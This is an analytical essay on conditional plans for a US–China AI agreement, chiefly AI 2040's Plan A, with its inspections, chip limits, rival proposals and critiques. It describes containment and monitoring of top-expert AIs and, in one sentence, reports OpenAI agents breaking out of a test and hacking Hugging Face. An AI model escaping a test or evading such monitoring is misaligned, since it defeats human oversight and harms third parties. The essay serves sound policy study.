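# Conditional Plans for an International AI Agreement: Which Regime Is Feasible Under Which Conditions

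## Conditional plans and the agreements they describe

A conditional plan is a course of action recommended only if stated conditions hold. Proposals for an international agreement on advanced AI take this form. Each would slow, stop or pool the development of the most capable systems, and each works only if governments want it and can check that the others comply. The most detailed is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a US research nonprofit. It describes a deal under which the United States and China let AI development continue, slowly and in public view. Rival proposals would halt development outright, cap the supply of AI chips, or hand the work to a single international project.

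### The premise, and who disputes it

The planners all assume that AI may soon be able to do AI research itself, and that neither the United States nor China will slow down while the other keeps going.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, explained to Lawfare, a legal and national-security publication, in August 2026 how AI could take over AI research. AI systems already write huge amounts of code at OpenAI and Anthropic. If they also ran the experiments, analysed the results and trained the next model, research would speed up, though nobody knows by how much. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Its feared end point is superintelligence, which nobody has built yet: AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo worries most about people losing control of such systems, then about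 the power the systems would give to whoever did control them, and then about frightened rivals starting a world war.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario but is not one of its six authors, describes the race between the United States and China in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, Washington comes to see the pace as dangerous, but analysts insist that if America slows down alone, China will continue and gain a strategic advantage. Beijing has similar fears, and it also has its own reason to want a deal, because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

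Critics dispute both halves. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, cited work by Sayash Kapoor and others that found AI systems still weak at proposing original research. Kokotajlo replied that his group's earlier forecast had not placed automated research before mid-2027, so its absence in mid-2026 means little. His reply is fair, but it leaves the premise untested. The planners also disagree on dates. Kokotajlo puts even odds on full automation by the end of 2028, while Thomas Larsen, who led the scenario, had 2030 as his midpoint.

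The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to describing the situation as a race with China. According to Kokotajlo, Ngo argues that a country that reached superintelligence first would lose control of it, so there is nothing to win, and that talk of a race only reinforces a harmful story. Kokotajlo granted that Ngo may be right. He has also changed his position on what the US should do. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that the US should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. If so, slowing down unilaterally hurts America less than the premise implies, and an international agreement becomes the second step.

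### What an agreement would control

The usual target is compute, the processing power that AI runs on. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide to the scenario on a Japanese consultancy's blog, explains why. Software crosses borders in seconds, but training a leading model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which come from a handful of factories and sit in data centres large enough to see from space. Planners count compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In the early October 2026 version of *AI 2040*, inspectors account for every company with more than about 2,800 H100-equivalents, or 0.001 percent of the world's compute in the story's 2029. That implies a world total of about 280 million.

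Developers use compute both to train models and to run them. In training, a computer adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the system performs well. Running the finished model is called inference, as when ChatGPT answers a question. An agreement can restrict training and leave inference mostly alone, which would let AI companies keep serving their customers. The weights also need protection, since anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Even *AI 2040*, which calls for unusual openness, would therefore keep them secret. Kokotajlo told Axios, in its *First look* at the plan, that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

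A covert project is a secret AI programme that a government or company runs in breach of an agreement, on chips it never declared.

Slowdown, pause and halt are different commitments, though people often use the words loosely. Under a slowdown, AI keeps improving, but more slowly than companies could manage. Governments can limit the pace of progress directly or impose a safety or transparency rule that slows it as a side effect; Kokotajlo does not separate the two. A pause stops development at a chosen point, with the expectation that it will resume. *AI 2040* has one in 2029, when new training stops while inspectors set up their checks, and another in 2035, when AI matches top human experts. A halt has no planned end date, and development resumes only after the world meets an exit condition, such as having reliable methods for keeping AI under human control.

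The distinction between a pause and a halt is not sharp. Rodriguez and Cox note that Plan A lets the pause run indefinitely if nobody has worked out how to align AI's goals with what people want.

### The conditions

A plan is less likely to succeed the more assumptions must hold at once. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with Google's April 2025 AI safety plan, which it breaks down into eight conditions that must all be true for the plan to work. If each condition has a 90 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all eight hold is only about 43 percent. A plan that can succeed in several ways is more robust, because one false assumption doesn't make the whole plan fail.

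For international agreements, three conditions do most of the sorting.

**Verification capacity** is what inspectors can establish about another country's AI work. They can count the chips in a building fairly easily. It is harder to tell whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, and harder still to judge whether a given piece of research is permitted. A plan that allows some research and forbids the rest will therefore tend to be harder to verify than a blanket ban. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that near-term research and government policy can reduce the costs and security concerns of later inspections. An agreement that is unworkable this year might therefore become workable after some investment in verification.

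**The share of chips accounted for** is the proportion of the world's AI compute whose location both sides know. Several similar figures for *AI 2040* measure different things. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centres that their owners could declare. *Introducing Plan A*, by Alexander, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to Hamamoto, the scenario's text says that by the end of the first year each side is confident the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. All of these are estimates for an inspection regime that doesn't exist. Even 1 percent of 280 million H100-equivalents is 2.8 million, which is still a lot of hardware.

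**Confidence that covert projects can be excluded** depends both on that count and on what a hidden programme could do with its chips. It might steal model weights, learn from published research or find a more efficient method. Two governments could agree on the size of the gap and still disagree about whether it was dangerous. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up post, which lists open research questions, a team member writes that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". The plan also relies on the two sides eventually agreeing about whether weight theft is possible.

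These conditions are positively correlated, because better inspections find more chips and so leave less room for a secret programme. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would make an agreement look less feasible than it is. But if inspections fail, we also lose confidence that the other conditions hold.

No agreement is possible unless governments want one, and *AI 2040* doesn't treat that as likely. In July 2026 Rodriguez and Cox reported that its authors put the odds of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20 percent. Hamamoto, who went back to the scenario's supplements in early October, gives a range of 3 to 15 percent for five of the six authors. Political will can shift quickly, though. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Kokotajlo raised his estimate from 15 to 18 percent. In late July more than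 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development.

### From four scenarios to a worked-out plan

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher made conditions central to their comparison of strategies in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025). They wrote it for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that regards extinction as a likely result of the current course of AI development. The paper describes four scenarios and, for each, the preconditions that would make it viable, its main difficulties and what a successful end would look like. It also rates each scenario on four risks, including "lock-in", a lasting authoritarian regime or other harmful order that nobody can undo.

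| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
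| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold back each other's AI programmes by threatening to sabotage them | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The paper's ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but it is useful on what each scenario requires. Threat of Sabotage, for example, requires security at AI projects to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to observe and interfere. The US National Project requires a lead over every other country, no war, no loss of control and no power grab by whoever runs it.

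Barnett and Scher favour the halt. To deal with the problem of political will, they would build the "off switch" (the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping) before there is any consensus on using it. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, their paper says that this route depends on the fewest conditions. That may be right, but those conditions could still be hard to meet. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, lists "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks.

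The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* on 9 July 2026. Thomas Larsen started work on it and had the final say on its content; his co-authors are Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The organisation's April 2025 forecast, *AI 2027*, which Vice President JD Vance read, describes a US–China race that ends badly. The organisation announced *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

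As Hamamoto explains, Plan A recommends a course of action to governments and predicts what would follow if they took it. Doubting that any president would propose such a deal therefore does not refute the recommendation, but showing that the deal would collapse would seriously weaken it.

The text has kept changing, with corrections as late as 23 September, so any figures cited from it need dates. Additions include tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August, a one-page summary for policymakers in September, and Kokotajlo's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

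### The competing plans

The AI Futures Project's follow-up post names four alternatives that might compete with Plan A: an indefinite halt, domestic regulation first, limits on GPUs (the chips that AI runs on), and a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. The post also suggests a variant of Plan A that restricts compute instead of algorithms, which a commenter in the project's launch discussion calls "Plan A*".

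*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which also cites CERN along with the aircraft maker Airbus, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" that want sovereignty and more influence over AI. The joint project in the table is more ambitious because it would keep every other project in the world behind it.

| Plan | What it would do | Deal with China? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Continue AI development slowly, under mutual inspection and with published research | Yes |
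| Compute-limited Plan A (Plan A*) | Slow AI by restricting the supply of chips instead of algorithms | Yes |
| Plan S | Halt frontier progress for at least several years, with conditions for resuming | Yes |
| GPU arms control | Limit how many AI chips countries hold or add | Yes |
| Joint project ("CERN for AI") | Build frontier AI in one international project and keep all others well behind | Yes |
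| Domestic-first Plan A | Regulate US companies enough for a long slowdown, then seek a deal if one is still needed | Later, if at all |
| Plan B | Slow down at home while slowing China by export controls, sabotage or strikes | No |
| Plan C | Spend part of the American lead on safety | No |
| Plan D | Race at nearly full speed, with a small share of resources for safety | No |

The name "Plan A" has two meanings. In October 2025 Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used the letters A to D to sort plans by how much political will they assume, and his Plan A is the category that assumes the most. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which he later co-wrote, is one particular agreement with its own dates, inspectors and limits. The meanings of the other letters have changed too. Greenblatt's Plan D is what a small safety team could do inside a company in the AI race, while *AI 2040* uses "Plan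 D" for the race itself.

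## How a plan is written out as a scenario and tested

A prescriptive scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of what would happen if governments followed a recommendation. People write one mainly to find out whether the parts of a plan fit together. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes testing a proposal by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The paper argues that many proposals for handling advanced AI fail this test, but that the attempt at least shows which parts need repair. Nobody has publicly worked out any of the rival plans in as much depth as Plan A. Most of them are more abstract so that they fit many possible futures.

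### How the writing works

Plan A assumes that AI improves very fast, that nobody yet knows how to align it reliably, and that it can replace most human workers. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an early reviewer, Andy Masley, who has no firm view on whether these assumptions are true. He was surprised at how hard it was to find holes in the conclusions once he granted the assumptions and good government at the global level. His reaction is useful because it separates doubts about the assumptions from doubts about what follows from them.

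In the scenario, the United States makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own incentives and tries to thwart America when that serves its interests, as Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". It makes this assumption because the plan is advice to the US government, and whether the advice is good depends heavily on how other countries react. The scenario therefore had to give China believable reasons to sign, and had to assume that China would cheat if it could.

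Then they write the events year by year, which forces them to choose an order. Someone drafting a list of principles can ask for both inspections and continued AI development without deciding which comes first. Alexander reports that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready, so the 2029 pause has to come first.

Setting dates also challenges the idea of going slowly until AI is safe. Alexander argues that Plan A can't take fifty years because arms control agreements tend to lapse, a hidden project would eventually catch up, and better chips and algorithms would one day let small laboratories train dangerous systems. Plan A is therefore meant to finish within a decade or two.

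The story branches where someone might cheat or make a mistake. According to Mowshowitz, the branches include aggressive cheating by China and a flawed safety case (a developer's argument that its system is safe) that regulators approve. In the main story the plan works, so we have to learn about its weaknesses mostly from the branches.

More than a dozen supplements give the details, including quantitative models. One especially important estimate is how much a cut in computing power would slow an intelligence explosion, the burst of progress expected once AI does its own research, because the effect of any compute limit depends on it. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut would make the explosion about six times slower, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The models may not have fully determined the story, though. For *AI 2027*, the same group took its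 compute figures directly from a model but used its models of timelines and takeoff mostly as a sanity check.

The last step is to change an assumption and see whether the plan still works. A plan can withstand a delay more easily than a permanent disagreement. In the scenario, both governments quickly become confident that they can prevent the theft of model weights, and companies resume building larger systems in January 2030. The AI Futures Project notes that this date isn't essential, since the pause could continue until both sides were confident. It is more concerned about the assumption that they can agree at all on whether theft is possible.

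### A worked example: limiting chips instead of algorithms

Plan A lets the world's stock of chips grow quickly and slows AI progress mainly by restricting the research that companies do with them. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, the plan caps growth in compute and robot production at fourfold a year and limits the US to 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032.

The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this hardware is "dry tinder", because companies could redirect it to frontier research as soon as the agreement failed. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that if the deal broke down in 2033, the intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster than it would have without the deal, so a process that would have taken a year might take two weeks. If the deal broke down in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster, and the same process might take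 a day.

The group's own estimate gives much the same answer for 2033. Suppose that each tenfold change in compute alters the speed by a factor of six, in either direction. Then

speed-up = 6^(log₁₀ of the growth in compute).

Three years of fourfold growth multiplies compute by 64, which gives a speed-up of about 25. The ends of the confidence interval, 3.5 and 8, give speed-ups of about 10 and 43. If the agreement limited the chip stock to doubling each year, compute would grow eightfold in three years and the race would restart about five times faster.

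The AI Futures Project thinks a deal that restricts chips but not algorithms would be easier to enforce, with less need to arrange for the destruction of new data centres if the deal collapsed. But several other parts of the plan would have to change.

Algorithms would keep improving, so the same chips would do more every year. How much more depends on whether researchers need huge experiments to make progress, which the group lists as an open question. If they don't need them, a fixed cap on chips would slow AI less and less, and the negotiators would have to lower the cap or go back to regulating research.

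With fewer chips, there would also be fewer AIs to do alignment research. Plan A has billions of expert-level AIs working on alignment during its long pause. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research, but that a billion aligned AIs thinking at 100 times human speed might manage it in a few years. With fewer AIs doing the research, the pause and the agreement would probably have to last longer.

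A tight limit on chips would also leave much less wealth to share. In the story, the US government pays its citizens a dividend pegged to compute, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for deflation. Other countries join partly for a share of the new wealth. With less to share, the story would have to give voters and foreign governments some other reason to accept the rules.

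Hidden chips would also matter more if the world total stayed near its 2029 level. A secret stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which is 1 percent of the story's 2029 world total, would then still be about 1 percent of the total in 2032. In the story, it is less than 0.06 percent of what the United States alone may own that year.

With the substitution, the inspection regime would stay almost the same, but most of the scenario's account of the 2030s would need rewriting. I would not count this as a refutation of either version.

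### What the authors hope to learn

The AI Futures Project argues that an abstract plan is hard to judge because nobody has worked through its tradeoffs in any particular world, and that it is more likely to contain hidden contradictions. The group's experience with *AI 2040*, which would limit both chips and robots through tradable permits, supports this. Chips can be compared by how many calculations they perform each second, but robots have no equivalent unit. The group has asked others to find a workable one or propose a different policy.

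Weapons posed a harder problem. If the United States and China agreed not to build AI superweapons, either could gain an advantage by building them in secret, but without an agreement they might end up in an arms race that could destroy the planet. A list of principles could have called for "military restraint" without addressing this problem.

These examples show that writing out a plan reveals problems but doesn't solve them. It also gives critics numbers to work with. Davidson could estimate how bad a breakdown in 2033 would be because the scenario contains dates and growth rates.

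The group would like other people to write scenarios for the rival plans, for versions of Plan A with one important feature changed, and for plans that are worse than Plan A but easier to carry out. It is also considering cash prizes for useful follow-up research. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo hopes Plan A will set a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or cutting safety rules, voters could ask what the proposal would lead to and whether that outcome is as good as Plan A's.

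There is reason to be wary of using one detailed scenario this way, because detail exposes a plan to criticism that vaguer rivals escape and also makes it look more serious than they do. More scenarios would help with both problems, but it is less clear who would act on them. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked who people were supposed to submit their scrutinised proposals to, given that nobody there runs a branch of government.

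### Other methods

Foresight teams usually describe several futures first and then test policies against them. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* defines scenario planning as a group of methods for evaluating strategies across several plausible futures. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published by the UK government in June 2026, combines six major uncertainties into five futures. It leaves out UK government action so that officials can test their own policies against each future.

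In *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues place five scenarios on a chart with one axis for how fast AI progresses and another for how concentrated its development is. The axes only help readers compare the results. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where they work, says it chose a method called morphological analysis to get beyond two-axis frameworks.

The team began with 25 factors that could affect major decisions and kept nine that were reasonably independent. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team threw out combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an all-out US–China AI race without automated AI research. It grouped the rest into about ten storylines, wrote them out year by year and revised them with help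 from 20 outside experts. The final set has five scenarios, with alternative endings.

The Centre chose not to give likelihoods, and its scenarios are not a sample of probable futures. It left out the case in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. The team made this choice because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because it considered the case unlikely.

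One of the nine questions is whether there is an international agreement. The answer is yes if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on AI development. This suits an official who wants to prepare for a world with such a treaty. It is less useful for deciding whether the treaty could work, because a yes-or-no answer leaves out inspection, cheating and bargaining. Plan A, by contrast, examines the treaty closely but in only one main version of the future.

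Two older methods from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, come closer to what a conditional plan needs. In assumption-based planning, analysts list the assumptions behind a plan and look for those that are both vulnerable and load-bearing, meaning that the plan would have to change if they failed. They then choose signposts that would warn of failure, actions that might prevent it, and hedges in case it happens anyway. For Plan A, one signpost might be a persistent disagreement between American and Chinese experts about the theft of model weights.

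Robust decision making relies more on computers. Analysts run a policy through a model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the combinations in which it fails, and look for changes that let it do tolerably well across most of them. This can catch failures that the chip example above would miss. For example, slow growth in chips and fast progress in algorithms might each be manageable alone but together make the agreement fail. However, the method needs a model that people trust, and people are far from trusting current models of AI progress.

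### Does the method work?

Adding events to a story makes it less probable, because each one also has to happen, but the detail can make the story feel more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in a 1983 paper. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion was only one possible reason for suspending relations.

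Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, had the opposite reaction to Plan A. He first felt that too many unlikely things had to go right, then decided he had mistaken a hard problem for an unrealistic plan. Mowshowitz adds that any future, including the real one, will contain surprising events. This is true, but when choosing a plan, it matters more how many of the scenario's particular events the plan depends on.

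Greenblatt's reply is better. He says that Plan A still works reasonably well if governments carry it out only partly or badly, and that verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. If he is right, it hardly matters that the exact scenario is unlikely. His claim is an untested judgement, but one could test it by writing a version of the scenario in which inspectors arrive late and half the rules never pass.

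Critics also object to the assumption that America makes only good decisions. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, called it so fantastic that smaller problems with the plan don't matter. Kokotajlo's answer, in an Axios interview that Mowshowitz quotes, is that it is still worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen. That seems right as a defence of giving the advice, but it is weaker as a defence of the plan for the 2030s, when the agreement has to survive several elections and America has to keep making good decisions throughout.

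Richard Ngo calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and says readers cannot easily tell which events its writers want and which they included for realism. Thomas Larsen has pointed readers to a supplement that separates the two. Ngo also suggested removing the dates, since people would fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a story like this needs dates and that critics would have complained if it had none.

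The rivals' behaviour deserves at least as much suspicion, because a believable motive in a scenario is weak evidence of what a government would do. An American team wrote China's moves, and the AI Futures Project says that it knows much more about AI than about politics and would welcome an analysis of how the Chinese Communist Party would view such a deal. One commentator in Mowshowitz's survey thinks China would accept equality with the United States but not an agreement that preserved American superiority.

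Role-play can do better, according to some experimental evidence. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting the decisions people made in six conflicts. Unaided judgement was right 28 percent of the time, game theorists 37 percent, and participants acting out the parties' roles 64 percent. Green did not test whether leaders make better choices after an exercise, and a superpower treaty is much bigger than most disputes that researchers can simulate. Still, his result is a reason to have separate people play China instead of leaving one team to write both sides.

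The numbers are another weak point. The group describes its economic model as "relatively scrappy" and admits that none of its members is an economist. Its members also disagreed about covert projects. Some members have good forecasting records. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt came second among 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest. That should raise our confidence in the technical premises somewhat, but it is little evidence about treaty negotiations.

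Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument unconvincing and wonders whether the policy recommendations based on it are any better. The journalist Shakeel Hashim replies that slower economic effects would not change the recommendations much. He is probably right about chip inspections. But the dividend helps explain why the public accepts the agreement, so an error in the economics could still make that acceptance less likely.

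Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks that planning of this kind "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues the opposite. The plan is adaptable in that it lets pauses continue until safety improves, but it seems less adaptable if AI advances less than expected. Another Astral Codex Ten reader asked how the ideal plan would change if AI progress stalled or slowed.

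Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has suggested that people who disagree about the speed of AI progress could settle in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and agree to take a slowdown seriously if enough of them appeared within a set time. Both sides might accept, since each expects events to prove it right. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have already crossed several supposed red lines with little hesitation.

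## Plan A: continued development under mutual inspection

In a July 2026 80,000 Hours interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo reduces Plan A to four principles: buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. To buy time, the United States and China would ban the runaway progress that he expects once AI does its own research, and let AI improve at roughly the pace of the last couple of decades. He thinks AI would then spread without much further effort, because companies that must publish their methods and can't race ahead will soon have rivals at the same level. Progress would be reversible because both sides would lose the data centres they had built under the deal if it collapsed.

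### Getting control of the chips

In the story, a president elected in 2028 proposes the deal. Neither government trusts the other, so the terms have to suit each of them even if the other cheats as much as it can. The governments start with hardware because they can count it.

New chips are the simplest part. Only a few companies design AI chips, including Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few can manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The two governments would tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and both would send inspectors to check. This would be a bigger change than Alexander suggests in *Introducing Plan A*, which calls it easy because it would only tighten existing restrictions. Washington designed its current export controls to keep advanced chips away from China, and it would now have to let Chinese inspectors into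 the factories.

Next, the governments would locate the chips that companies already own. Most are in data centres too large to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander expects this search to find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

Owners then move their chips to declared sites, which the plan calls "whitesites". Auditors from the other country can enter these sites and check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment. From then on, new chips go from the factory to a declared site.

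The two governments sign before the monitoring equipment is ready. The 2029 pause in training is a stopgap until it is, and nobody expects the pause to solve alignment.

### Training under a shared ceiling

Training resumes in January 2030. Today's frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, continue to build and sell models, but they must train them at declared sites and keep them below a capability ceiling. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, and people everywhere can use the resulting AIs. Data centres that serve customers stay private, while those that train models publish logs of what they do.

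A common ceiling lets whoever is behind catch up. One reader in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion couldn't see how the United States would keep its lead. Under Plan A, it mostly wouldn't. Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to reach the frontier because he thinks a monopoly on advanced AI would be terrible no matter who held it. The chance to catch up makes the deal attractive to Beijing, but it also gives Washington a reason to refuse.

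Even under the ceiling, the economy in the story is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. Growth this fast would create a new kind of arms race. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing at 150 percent a year and a Chinese one at 100 percent. If they started at the same size, America's would be (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about nine times, as large after ten years. The countries therefore cap growth at one doubling a year through tradable compute permits, and confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all of them monitor. Inspection, which began with data centres, now covers much of heavy industry as well.

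In the mid-2030s, the countries hold AI at top-expert level, about as good as the best human experts in every field. Alexander gives two reasons for stopping there. Such systems may be similar enough to today's AIs that current alignment methods more or less work on them. If those methods fail, people can still contain the AIs. Network connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying the model weights over them would take decades, and guards would search everyone entering or leaving. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the systems did and refer anything suspicious to a human. These measures would not contain a superintelligence. One reply in the launch discussion adds that if they couldn't contain top-expert-level AI either, the countries would have to stop at a lower level.

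They would then put the AIs to work on alignment. The first goal is to produce AIs that are honest and cooperative, even without a guarantee that they'll stay that way in every situation. Huge numbers of these AIs would look for AI designs that people can understand thoroughly or even prove things about. Alexander writes of spending about ten years on this, though the scenario's dates leave only about five.

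Around 2040, once governments are very sure these AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over the most dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons. People still make ordinary policy. In the story, superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure, they should have it.

The offer of 2100 may seem to contradict his argument that an arms control agreement can't last fifty years. He answers that the dangers of going slowly, such as cheating and war, come from people, and that putting trustworthy AIs in charge of the weapons would remove most of those dangers. But this only works if alignment research has already succeeded for top-expert-level AI. Until it does, the hold continues and people keep control of the weapons, so the agreement still depends on human politics.

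### Separate regulators

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, and the other participating countries can see what those companies are doing. There is no world AI agency. The scenario calls the participating countries the Consortium. Their basic rule is to show one another all their AI research and, if one of them objects to something, to discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

This arrangement suits countries that don't trust each other, since neither superpower has to put its companies under a body that the other might come to dominate. It also fits Kokotajlo's fear of concentrated power, because an agency that could approve or forbid every advanced AI in the world would be well worth capturing.

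The plan would require a great deal of diplomacy. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the deal would look more like American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War than like a treaty, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. He points out that the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project at the time, so close cooperation doesn't require trust. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the wartime allies had a common enemy and fell out soon after defeating it.

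It is also unclear whether private companies would stay in charge of development. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that a government worried enough about superintelligence to make a deal with China would take over its AI companies. The reader notes that American law already provides the means, and that a candidate could easily promise a takeover in an election about AI. Inspections could continue after a takeover, but AI probably could no longer be spread among many competing companies.

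Other countries join after the United States and China agree. They accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander describes them as observers with only a nominal vote. He considers their membership a nice gesture rather than a necessity, because no other country can do much with AI.

That seems wrong for at least some of them. TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, and the plan for making progress reversible involves building data centres in third countries. According to the summary 80,000 Hours published with the interview, the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. A country with neither could still read the published research, and its companies could use it.

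### Why the plan favours chips over algorithms

AI improves partly because companies train it with more compute and partly because researchers find algorithms that get more out of the same compute. Under Plan A, the Consortium tries to make most of the improvement come from compute, because governments can guard chips but can't take back an algorithm once people have read about it, and a covert project can read about it too.

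A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that what a project can achieve depends on

effective compute = number of chips × efficiency of its algorithms.

In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. According to a member of the AI Futures Project, the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them go to AI research. Open research therefore begins with about 200 times as many chips as the covert project.

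Now suppose that open research increases its effective compute a hundredfold. If the increase comes entirely from adding chips, its advantage grows from 200-fold to 20,000-fold and the covert project gains nothing. If it comes entirely from published algorithms, the covert project gets the same hundredfold increase. Its 500,000 chips can then do the work of 50 million, half of what all open research had in 2029, when the two governments were alarmed enough to stop training.

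The real difference would be smaller, because some algorithmic advances are hard to copy. Anyone can use a new architecture after reading a paper about it. Other advances depend on huge libraries of training tasks, on software written for particular chips, or on methods that work only at large scale. The scenario recommends that regulators steer companies towards the advances that are hard to copy.

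Publication is supposed to discourage algorithmic research in general, since a company that has to share a discovery can't make much money from it. When a reader objected that this would lead companies to underinvest, a member of the project replied that it was "a feature, not a bug". The member also accepted that some algorithmic progress will happen anyway, because people probably can't solve alignment without it.

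Publication probably would not discourage research enough. Researchers like to publish, and universities have long relied on this. One participant in the launch discussion said that Romeo Dean, a co-author of the scenario, found this point compelling when a podcast host raised it, and conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

The preference for chips also depends on being able to destroy the new ones if the deal fails. Otherwise, every year of the agreement adds to the stock of chips that Davidson compares to dry tinder.

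### A dangerous algorithm on modest hardware

Guarding chips achieves little if someone finds a method for building dangerous AI without many of them. One critic in the launch discussion thinks that researchers who are free to publish will probably find such a method. The critic quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects the crucial advance to come from people working with toy models. Byrnes believes that once this advance is public, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

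A participant who agrees with the paper replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The participant gave no evidence for this figure, but if it is right, small laboratories benefit much less from published research than large ones do. Suppose that research makes the largest training runs a thousand times more efficient, and that nine-tenths of this gain, measured in orders of magnitude, appears only at large scale. A small laboratory's training runs would then become about twice as efficient (1,000^0.1 ≈ 2).

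A commenter answering a similar question under Mowshowitz's survey of reactions argued that, historically, sudden design improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses seem to have been rare. The commenter also saw no argument that Plan A would put much more effort into finding them.

From the mid-2030s, though, Plan A has billions of top-expert-level AIs working on alignment, far more research effort than the field has ever had, and the project itself expects this work to improve algorithms as a side effect. The historical record may also mislead us, because most of the best-funded researchers have worked for companies with huge data centres and had a strong incentive to look for methods that use them. A covert project with few chips would look for methods that need few chips.

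Gradual progress could have the same effect as a breakthrough. Another reader in the launch discussion estimates that better hardware and better software each cut the cost of AI by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. Over a five-year hold, the two together would cut the cost of a billion-dollar system to between $1 million and $10 million. Plan A controls who gets the new chips, so the software half of this estimate matters more. At the reader's rates, software alone would cut the cost to between about $30 million and $100 million, which many companies and most governments could afford. The plan is meant to slow software progress below these rates, but nobody knows by how much.

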